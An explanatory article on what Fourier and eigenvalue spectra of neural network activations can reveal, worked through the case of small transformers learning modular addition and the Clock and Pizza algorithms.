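# What spectral analysis of activations can and cannot reveal about model computation

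## What is a spectrum of activations, and what is it taken over?

In spectral analysis of activations, a researcher records the numbers a neural network produces while it processes its inputs, rewrites them as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and looks for frequencies that are much stronger than the rest. The technique comes from signal processing, and neuroscientists have long used it on brain recordings. In interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, spectral peaks helped researchers make an early discovery. They found that small networks that had learned modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like the hours on a clock) used waves to compute those sums. Activations in large language models have similar peaks, but a plot of the spectrum rarely shows whether those peaks are also part of a computation.

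### The numbers inside a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or numbers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside language models, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, so "7" has the same embedding in every sentence.

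From there, the network keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate in updating it. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes weighted sums of the vector's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and computes weighted sums of the results. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a web publication on the internals of transformers, describes both kinds of layer as reading from the residual stream through a linear projection and adding their result back to it. A last step converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. An activation is any number or vector computed along the way, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position or the output of a single MLP neuron.

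### From a list of values to a spectrum

Take one entry of the embedding and write down its value for the number 0, then for 1, then for 2, and so on up to 999. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a list as waves. For a list of N values x₀, x₁, …, it computes

$$X_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1.$$

The factor in front is a convention that some authors leave out. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine (e^(−iθ) = cos θ − i sin θ), so the formula multiplies the list, entry by entry, by these two waves, which complete k cycles over its length, and adds up the products. The products accumulate where the list rises and falls in step with a wave and cancel where it does not. Each X_k is a complex number whose length is the amplitude of the wave and whose angle is the phase, the point in the cycle at which the wave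 starts. The squared length is the power, and a plot of power against the frequency k/N is the power spectrum.

The list cos(2πn/10), for n from 0 to 999, repeats every ten entries and completes 100 cycles. The sum is zero for every k except 100 and its mirror image, 900, where the power is 250, so up to frequency one half the spectrum is a single peak at 1/10. Shifting the wave so that its crests fall on 3, 13 and 23 instead of 0, 10 and 20 changes the phase by three tenths of a cycle but leaves the power unchanged. A plot of power alone therefore doesn't show which last digit the crests fall on.

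The mirror image at 900 appears because the wave is sampled only at whole numbers. A cosine wave of frequency 9/10 completes nine tenths of a cycle between entries, so at every entry it has the same value as one of frequency 1/10: cos(2π·0.9n) = cos(2πn − 2π·0.1n) = cos(2π·0.1n). The fastest pattern a list can hold alternates up and down, with a period of two entries and a frequency of one half. Any higher frequency is indistinguishable from one in the range up to one half. For a list of real numbers, the power at k therefore equals the power at N − k, and half the spectrum is enough. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and accordingly plotted 56 frequencies.

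A repeating pattern that isn't smooth produces extra peaks. For example, a list with a 1 at every multiple of ten and a 0 everywhere else has a spectrum with equally high peaks at frequencies 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10. The peaks above 1/10 are harmonics, which appear because building a sharp pattern takes several waves. Peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2 can therefore come from a single source.

An embedding has many entries, and each has its own spectrum. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyse the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in a range of language models. They compute the spectrum of each entry across the numbers, then add up the powers at each frequency. If the total at one frequency is visibly higher than at neighbouring frequencies, they call it a spike. The total measures how strong a wave is across the whole vector. They point out that it doesn't show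 which directions in the vector carry the wave, and that two sets of embeddings with identical spectra can differ greatly in what a simple classifier can extract from them.

### What the waves run along

The formula is the same whatever n stands for. It requires an order whose steps mean the same thing throughout, and the researcher picks that order.

In the examples so far, n is the value of the input number, so a peak at 1/10 means that the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit have something in common. The researcher puts the embeddings of 0 to 999 in order after collecting them. The network never processes these numbers in sequence, so the peak doesn't mean that anything inside it goes up and down over time.

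When the axis is token position, the list follows one neuron along a text. *Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) applied this to BERT, an early transformer from Google, using a close relative of the Fourier transform that has only cosines. High frequencies here correspond to activations that change from word to word, and low frequencies to activations that drift over a whole document. Folding matters on this axis too, because a wave observed once per token cannot have a period below two tokens. The paper's table lists a period of one to two tokens for the fastest band, but by the paper's own formula the band covers roughly two to eight.

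Some authors assign units of time to the token axis. In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) fed six language models a stream of four-word sentences (four syllables, in Chinese), each made of two phrases of equal length. They also played Chinese material to 26 people with electrodes in their brains. The listeners heard one syllable every 250 milliseconds and therefore one sentence per second, so a 1 Hz brain response was a rhythm in real time. The models' activations have no such timing, so the researchers assigned them a rate of four per second. At that rate, a peak at 1 Hz in a model means that something recurs every four words, and a peak at 2 Hz means that something recurs every two. The spectrum can't show anything above 2 Hz, and the word rate itself, 4 Hz, folds back onto zero. It is reasonable to compare models and brains by how many words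 pass before a pattern recurs, but the model's frequencies in hertz depend on the rate the researchers chose.

The spectrum can also be taken over depth. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, follow each entry of the vector through a model's layers, hoping that the spectrum will differ when the model makes things up. They take four vectors from every layer: the attention output, the residual stream after that output is added, the MLP output and the layer's final output. A model with 32 layers therefore gives a list of 128 values for each entry. Because four different kinds of quantity alternate along this list, it would repeat every four values even if nothing changed from one layer to the next, so a peak at frequency 1/4 could come from the layout alone.

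### The other meaning of "spectral"

Researchers also use "spectrum" to mean the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which involve no waves. This matrix is a square table, computed from the activations for many inputs, of how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first principal component as the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one as the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variance. The eigenvalues are the variances along these directions, from largest to smallest.

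The eigenvalue spectrum is not taken over an ordered axis, so shuffling the inputs leaves it unchanged, whereas a Fourier spectrum over the same inputs would change. The eigenvalues measure how evenly a network spreads its activity over its dimensions. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the eigenvalues of MLP activations as a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k^(−α), and reports α between about 1.1 and 1.3 for models such as LLaMA. In a layer with 3,072 dimensions, α = 1.2 means that about 120 directions, or 4%, hold 80% of the variance.

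A large eigenvalue means only that the activations have high variance along the corresponding direction. Dyer and Kording illustrate this limit with three data sets that have the same principal components but different shapes: a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and a drawing of a dinosaur.

### When a peak counts as evidence

Any list of 1,000 real numbers can be written exactly as a constant plus 500 waves, whether the numbers come from a trained network, an untrained one, or no network at all. Since all activations "decompose into Fourier components", the decomposition is only informative if it is sparse, meaning that a few waves carry most of the power. In the embeddings of the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 frequencies had more than negligible strength. Random embeddings would have spread their power over all 56.

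Few cases are so clear, and noise also has peaks. In the spectrum of 1,000 independent random values, the strongest of the 500 or so frequencies typically has almost seven times the average power. A tall peak alone is therefore not enough to show structure. Researchers have to compare it with a null model, which is artificial or control data that shares the basic properties of the real data but lacks the structure in question.

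The simplest null model is a shuffle. In *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language*, Ou, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for periods in surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each token is to a language model. They shuffle each document's values 100 times, record the highest power in each shuffled version, and accept a peak in the real document only if it exceeds a set percentage of those maxima. Maxima are the right comparison because the search in the real data also looks for the tallest peak. One newspaper document, a set of television listings with a rigid format, passes at the 99% level with a period of about 53 tokens. Most of the study uses a 90% level, at which one document in ten would pass even if its tokens were in random order. On average, about 15% passed. This modest excess explains why the procedure has a second stage, which checks whether the text also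 resembles itself when shifted by the candidate period. About two thirds of the documents with a candidate period passed this check.

Shuffling also destroys every kind of order at once. A list that merely drifts upward will have more low-frequency power than its shuffled copies, even if nothing in it repeats. A better null model removes only the structure that the researcher wants to make a claim about. An and colleagues wanted to make a claim about grammar, so their control keeps the words but changes their order within each sentence, which stops nouns and verbs from recurring at fixed places. They had reason to worry about this because *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (2017) had reported peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz, strikingly like those in brain recordings, from a model that used only vectors for individual words.

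### Present, readable, used

If a peak is larger than a good null model predicts, the activations contain a pattern. A researcher who wants to know more has to use other tools.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to recover some property, such as the last digit of a number, from activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but they urge care about what follows from its presence. Because the probe is added from outside the network, its success shows that a researcher can extract the information, but not whether any later layer does.

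Ablation and patching intervene in the network. In an ablation, the researcher removes a layer, neuron or direction and checks which behaviours get worse. Because the Fourier transform is reversible, the researcher can also remove a single frequency. They set its component to zero, transform back, and run the network on the result.

Patching replaces an activation with one copied from another run, instead of deleting it. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues use, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to change it in this context. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), reviewing earlier work on the method, notes that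 results vary with the prompts, the size of the patch and the measure of success, and that they support a causal contribution in one set-up but don't explain the algorithm.

These tools correspond to three claims, from weakest to strongest. A pattern is *present* if it exists in the activations. It is *readable* if a simple method, such as a linear probe, can extract information from it. It is *used* if the network's output depends on it.

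A network's activations can contain a period that a probe can partly read but the network does not use. In an invented example, a network classifies whole numbers from 0 to 999 by whether they are above 500. Its embedding of n has two entries, n/1000 and cos(2πn/10), and its output depends only on the first. The spectrum of the second entry has a clear peak at 1/10, so a period of ten is present. A probe can tell numbers that end in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2 from the rest, but it cannot tell a final 3 from a final 7, because the cosine has the same value for both. Setting the second entry to zero, or patching in its value from another number, changes none of the network's answers.

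A milder version of this happens in real networks, even the best understood ones. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies in the embeddings of the modular addition network, but only five appeared to play a significant part in later layers.

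## How can a network add numbers with waves?

Nanda and colleagues could tell that their network used only five of the six frequencies in its embedding because they had worked out how it adds from its weights. Modular addition is the best-understood case of a neural network computing with waves, and it shows how much work it takes to establish a mechanism after finding a spectral peak.

### A task that networks learn late

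The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output a + b mod p, which means adding them and subtracting p if the total is p or more. With p = 113, the inputs 50 and 80 give 130 − 113 = 17. Each input number is encoded as a list of 113 entries, all 0 except for a single 1, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. Researchers train the network on some of the p² possible pairs and test it on the others.

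In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers learning such tasks soon answer every training pair correctly but fail on the held-out pairs. After much more training, accuracy on the held-out pairs climbs steeply, which is called grokking. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had one attention layer and one MLP with 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. It had memorised them after about 1,400 passes through the data but took about 10,000 to get the other pairs right. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) found the same jump in a simpler network, with two layers of weights and no attention, and wrote down formulas for weights that solve the task.

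### Addition as rotation

The embedding places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113. This point lies ka/113 of a turn around the circle. With k = 1, the circle is a clock face with 113 hours. With k = 14, consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart, or about an eighth. For any k, counting up by 113 makes k full turns and returns to the starting point, which gives the wrap-around that the task requires.

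Adding two numbers now means adding two angles. The network has only the cosines and sines of those angles, but the angle-addition identities turn these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

For 50 and 80 with k = 1, the first identity gives 0.2442 + 0.3413 = 0.5855, which is the cosine of 17/113 of a turn. The network gets the position of 17 without subtracting 113.

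It then has to score every candidate answer c. A third identity does this:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers, so the output layer can store them as weights, and the score is a weighted sum. The score equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. The network adds these scores over several frequencies, and its answer is the c with the highest total.

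### Why one wave is not enough

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, a margin of only about 0.0015. Choosing another frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, steps of any other frequency's size still visit all 113 positions on the circle, so some wrong answer always lands next to the right one. With frequency 14, for example, an answer 8 away lands there, since 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of 113.

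Adding up the scores from different frequencies works because each frequency has different near misses. The table gives the scores of the right answer and three wrong ones at the five frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, assuming all five count equally.

| Frequency k | Right answer | 1 away | 8 away | 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
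| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |
| Lead of the right answer | | 6.97 | 3.60 | 2.41 |

The right answer now scores about 7 higher than its neighbours. The highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 away and scores 2.41 lower than the right one. With all 56 frequencies, the right answer would score 56 and every wrong answer would score exactly −0.5.

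The size of the lead matters because the network makes each answer's probability proportional to e^score. To make the right answer a hundred times as likely as the next most likely answer, a network with only frequency 1 would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. With the five frequencies, a factor of about 2 is enough. Large scores need large weights, and researchers usually train these networks with weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step.

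He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, measured the benefit of using more frequencies. They built networks for p = 23 from the formulas, always with 128 neurons of the same strength, and varied only the number of frequencies. The loss measures error and is zero when answers are correct and fully confident. It averaged 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two and 0.03 with four, and was below 10⁻¹⁴ with all eleven.

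### Where the multiplication happens

The identities require products such as cos wa · cos wb, but an MLP only computes weighted sums and applies a fixed nonlinear function to them. Gromov's network shows how a nonlinear function can supply the products. Each neuron adds one wave in a to one wave in b and squares the result. If A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases of the two waves, then

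$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B).$$

The term cos(A + B) is a wave in a + b, and the other terms are unwanted. The network multiplies the neuron's output by a weight of cos(wc + φ₃) for each candidate answer c. One of the resulting waves is cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every neuron, this wave peaks at the right answer in each one, and the peaks add up. The other waves have phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they largely cancel when summed over many neurons.

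The trained networks came close to this design. Their values of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. They also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs with random phases, because training can adjust individual phases to better cancel the unwanted terms. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later extended the formulas to modular multiplication and to sums of many terms.

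This design depends on phases, which a power spectrum discards. In another of their constructed networks, He and colleagues kept all eleven frequencies at full strength but drew the phases from only a fifth of the circle. The loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a network that gives every answer the same probability. With phases spread around the whole circle, the loss was below 10⁻¹⁴. The power spectra of the neurons' weights are the same in both networks, so a plot of power would not show which one adds correctly.

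Most real networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, instead of squaring. ReLU also works because ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and |x|, like x², treats positive and negative inputs alike. He et al. tested this by replacing the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, which is chance for p = 23, with x or x³.

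Attention gives a transformer a second way to multiply, because it scales vectors by attention weights that themselves depend on the input. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, each of the four attention heads had weights that followed a wave at a single frequency. Two heads multiplied that wave by embedding waves of the same frequency, and the other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

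### How the researchers tested the explanation

The sparse embedding spectrum had suggested the algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues tested it by first examining the weights that lead from the MLP's 512 neurons to the scores. These weights consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine in c for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. They then measured the neurons' activity along these directions over all pairs of inputs. Along each one, a single wave in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five waves cos w(a + b − c) explained 95% of the variance in the final scores, which are 113 numbers for each of 12,769 pairs.

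This is stronger evidence than a successful linear probe because the directions came from the network's own output weights, so its output depends on the activations along them.

The researchers then intervened. The table shows the loss after each change. Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
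| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of MLP activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with the five fitted waves | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. In four more networks trained from different random starting weights, the researchers found three or four key frequencies per network, with a different set in each. Removing these key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it slightly.

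The replacements are more convincing evidence for the algorithm than the deletion. The output weights use almost nothing but the ten directions, so deleting those directions was bound to ruin the answers, whatever they contained. The deletion supports the algorithm only together with the finding that the directions contain waves in a + b. In the replacements, the researchers substituted their formulas' predictions for the activity of most neurons, and the network still added correctly. The improvements in loss are tiny in absolute terms, but they suggest that the formulas leave out mostly noise.

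Together, these results support the claim that the network uses the waves. The embedding's peaks alone would have shown only that the waves are present. *Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) describes small networks whose embeddings also form circles but that process them differently, so the peaks would not have identified the algorithm either. The explanation is incomplete, because 79 neurons did not fit a single-frequency formula well.

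### Why training finds waves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could trace how it formed. At earlier stages of training, they measured the network's loss with only the five final frequencies kept in its scores. This restricted loss began to fall well before accuracy on held-out pairs improved. They describe three phases: memorisation up to about 1,400 passes, a gradual build-up of the wave algorithm until about 9,400, and then a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. Held-out accuracy jumps only during the cleanup, so grokking looks sudden when measured by accuracy, even though the waves grow gradually.

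Some networks answer every pair correctly without a sparse spectrum, so we still need to explain why training favors waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains the preference by comparing the margins of different solutions. A solution's margin is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, on the pair where that lead is smallest, for a fixed total size of the weights. If training includes a very small penalty on weight size and finds the best solution, that solution approaches the largest possible margin. The paper proves that in a network with the largest margin, each neuron's weights are pure cosines at a single frequency, with the same phase condition that Gromov found.

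A neuron contributes most to the margin when it puts its whole weight budget into a single frequency. Averaged over all pairs, its contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three amplitudes, one each from the weights for a, b and c. If the neuron splits its budget evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to only 71% of what one frequency would have given.

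The proof assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113) that square their input, an unusual measure of weight size, and training on the complete addition table. When Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with the ordinary measure of weight size, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power at one frequency.

The theorem also predicts that every frequency appears somewhere in the network. This holds for two-layer networks but not for the transformers. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, compares the two types for p = 29. The two-layer network uses all 14 possible frequencies, while one transformer used only frequencies 1 and 12, and other training runs settled on other frequencies. Lin's method looks for the main patterns in how changes to the weights would affect the outputs. In the two-layer network, the leading patterns overlap almost perfectly with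 the set of all waves in a and in b, even before training. This overlap is limited evidence for waves, because waves at all 14 frequencies can add up to any function of a, apart from a constant. The transformer is a better test because its leading patterns matched the waves at just two frequencies, with a score of about 3.9 out of 4, compared with about 0.15 for random directions.

A margin argument identifies the best solution without showing how training gets there. He and colleagues follow the weights themselves. A neuron with random starting weights contains a little of every frequency. For each frequency, let α be its amplitude in the neuron's input weights, β its amplitude in the output weights, and D the mismatch between their phases, which is zero when the phases fit together as the algorithm requires. While the weights are still small, these quantities change approximately as follows:

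$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

Each frequency's equations involve no other frequency, so each grows independently. A frequency's amplitudes grow faster when its phases are closer to alignment, and larger amplitudes align the phases faster, so a small initial advantage becomes a large one. For example, if two frequencies in one neuron are already aligned, with α = √2β, and one starts with amplitudes 10% larger than the other's, the smaller will have grown only tenfold when the larger has grown a hundredfold. He et al. compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets.

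These results also rest on simplifying assumptions: neurons that square, the complete addition table, very small starting weights, and a continuous version of gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The proof that phases align assumes each neuron starts with a single frequency. The proof that one frequency wins assumes all frequencies start at equal strength, so only the phase mismatch determines which one wins. In experiments with ReLU neurons, p = 23 and ordinary random starting weights, the trained neurons still ended up with a single frequency and matching phases. The researchers tracked the competition between frequencies in networks with squaring neurons and small random starting weights, where the winners tended to be the frequencies that began with larger amplitudes and smaller mismatches. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a similar network,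 also with squaring neurons, and finds that it acquires its frequencies one at a time.

Both the margin proof and the lottery account rewrite the weights as waves before the analysis begins. Wang, Yao and colleagues instead derive the waves from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026). For each value x of the first input, they tabulate which pairs of second input b and answer c occur. In modular addition c is always b + x, so the table is a p × p grid with a single 1 in each row, x places to the right of the diagonal, wrapping around at the edge. Multiplying a list of p numbers by this table shifts the list by x places.

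They show that early in training the data affect the weights mainly through these tables. They then look for patterns that every shift only multiplies by a constant, because the equations separate along such patterns. If F is such a pattern, a shift by one place gives F(y + 1) = ωF(y) for some number ω, so each entry is the previous one multiplied by ω. After p steps the pattern must return to its starting value, so ω^p = 1. The only patterns that satisfy this are the p waves of the discrete Fourier transform. It follows that the frequencies grow independently and the phases align.

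This derivation assumes small starting weights, a nonlinear function that is smooth and curved at zero, and data in which neither input alone gives information about the answer. It covers only the leading terms of the gradient, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the approximation holds throughout training. Their experiments fit the curvature condition. Networks with a linear function, or with tanh, which has no curvature at zero, generalised poorly, while squaring networks generalised well. ReLU networks also generalised well, although their kink at zero puts them outside the main proof. In a direct test with p = 7, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. Only three frequencies are possible when p = 7, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

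Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using a task for which the theory predicts patterns other than sine waves. They chose XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers written in binary and outputs a 1 wherever their digits differ. The tables for XOR rearrange a list differently from those for modular addition, and the patterns they leave unchanged except for a constant factor consist only of +1s and −1s. Networks trained on XOR developed weights close to these patterns. This suggests that the waves in modular addition come from the task's cyclic structure rather than from a general tendency of neural networks to learn waves.

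The theories differ more on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation. Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of their training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, their networks got perfect accuracy on the training data and zero on held-out pairs. But Gromov's networks grokked with plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no regularisation, so weight decay is not always necessary, although it made grokking faster. Training also does not always produce a circle. Muşat trained networks with two-dimensional embeddings for p = 17 from 100 random starts at each of several strengths of weight decay. At most 18 of each hundred formed circles. The others mostly arranged their embeddings in grids, often imperfect ones, and on average they did worse on held-out pairs.

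## Can networks with the same spectrum run different algorithms?

Even when training arranges the embeddings in a circle, the rest of the network can use that circle in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that two small transformers trained to add modulo 59 used different algorithms.

The two networks differ only in their attention. One has ordinary attention, like the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. The other has constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight regardless of what they are, so it can only add their embeddings. The two networks' embeddings look alike. In both networks, the four strongest principal components of the embeddings have, on average, about 99.8% of their power at their strongest frequency, so their spectrum has a few sharp peaks and almost nothing else.

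### Multiplying or averaging

The network with ordinary attention uses the angle-addition algorithm, which multiplies the cosines and sines of the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock. With w = 2πk/59, each frequency k contributes the following to the score of a candidate answer c:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

In the other network, the MLP receives only the average of the two embeddings, which is the point halfway between a and b, inside the circle. Its coordinates are

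$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

$$\tfrac12(\sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre, at the angle w(a+b)/2. All pairs with the same answer share this line, because adding 59 to a+b rotates the line by a whole number of half turns, which leaves it unchanged. To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like thin slices of pizza, which gave the algorithm its name.

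A midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, so the network needs a quantity that is the same on both sides. Absolute values provide one, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t, with an error of at most 0.17. If t is w(a+b)/2, subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates gives

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\bigl(|\cos t| - |\sin t|\bigr) \approx \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b).$$

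The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The output layer combines the two with its stored values of cos wc and sin wc, as in the Clock:

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Zhong and colleagues prove that every weighted sum of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats a and b alike is cos(w(a−b)/2) times some function of a + b. So the factor appears as soon as a network adds the embeddings, before any nonlinear step. For k = 1, the factor is 0.99 for the inputs 10 and 12, but only 0.03 for 10 and 39, which lie almost opposite each other. The midpoint of an opposite pair is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, so the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the others.

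He and colleagues derive a related weakness for networks that use the same weights for both inputs and then square the result. In these networks, the factor is cos²(w(a−b)/2). Multiplying it out gives a wave that peaks at c = a + b and two waves half the size that peak at c = 2a and c = 2b. For the inputs 3 and 8, a network with all frequencies gives its highest score to 11, but it also has false peaks half as high at 6 and 16.

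### How the researchers told them apart

The extra factor makes the right answer's score from each frequency depend on the difference a − b in the Pizza, while in the Clock that score is the same for every pair. To test for this dependence, Zhong and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference, measured how much the right answer's score varied within each group, and divided the average within-group variation by the variation over all pairs. They call the result distance irrelevance. It is near 0 if the difference determines the score and near 1 if the difference has no effect.

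A second measure, gradient symmetry, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the embeddings of a and b. The score responds equally to both if the network only adds the embeddings, but if the network multiplies them, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

| Measure | Ordinary attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the strongest frequency, average of four components | 99.8% | 99.8% |
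| Gradient symmetry | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The researchers then kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embeddings at a time and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all 205,379 scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. (The paper calls this network Model A, though one sentence swaps the labels.)

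Gradient symmetry is weak evidence here, because constant attention adds the embeddings by design and so almost guarantees it. A network with ordinary attention is more informative because it can also multiply its inputs. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues found one with a width of 1,024 that had learned the Pizza algorithm. It had circular embeddings, a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

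They also trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. As attention became stronger, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at stronger attention. This comparison covers only networks with circular embeddings, about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the paper does not explain their algorithms.

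### Circles that stay visible but contribute little

Having several circles reduces the Pizza's problem with opposite pairs, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network also learned a more specific remedy. Its embeddings contain three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and three companion circles with twice those frequencies. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so two numbers half a turn apart on a main circle land on the same point of its companion. If w belongs to the main circle, the companion contributes

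$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For an opposite pair, cos w(a−b) is −1, so the companion adds a full-sized wave where the main circle has none.

In a spectrum, the companions look like three more features. Frequencies above half of 59 fold back, so 44 appears at 15, 34 at 25 and 88 at 29. The six circles produce peaks at 3, 6, 15, 17, 25 and 29, and the plot doesn't show which ones do most of the work. With only the main circles, the network still answered 99.7% of pairs correctly. With only the companions, it managed 16.7%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 91.4% for the first six principal components, which it describes as three circles, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

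Zhong and colleagues suspect that companion circles form early in training to compensate for the main circles, and that weight decay later reduces their role without eliminating them. In one network, after 600 passes through the data, removing a companion-like circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

The companions change the scores more than the accuracy suggests. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a similar constant-attention network, also with p = 59. When they fitted both formulas to the whole network's scores, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though constant attention cannot multiply the inputs.

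Yip and colleagues traced this to the neurons' weaker waves. Each neuron mostly follows one frequency, and its second-strongest wave nearly always has twice that frequency. The main waves reach the output through the absolute-value half of ReLU, and the double-frequency waves through its linear half. When they counted only the absolute-value half, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

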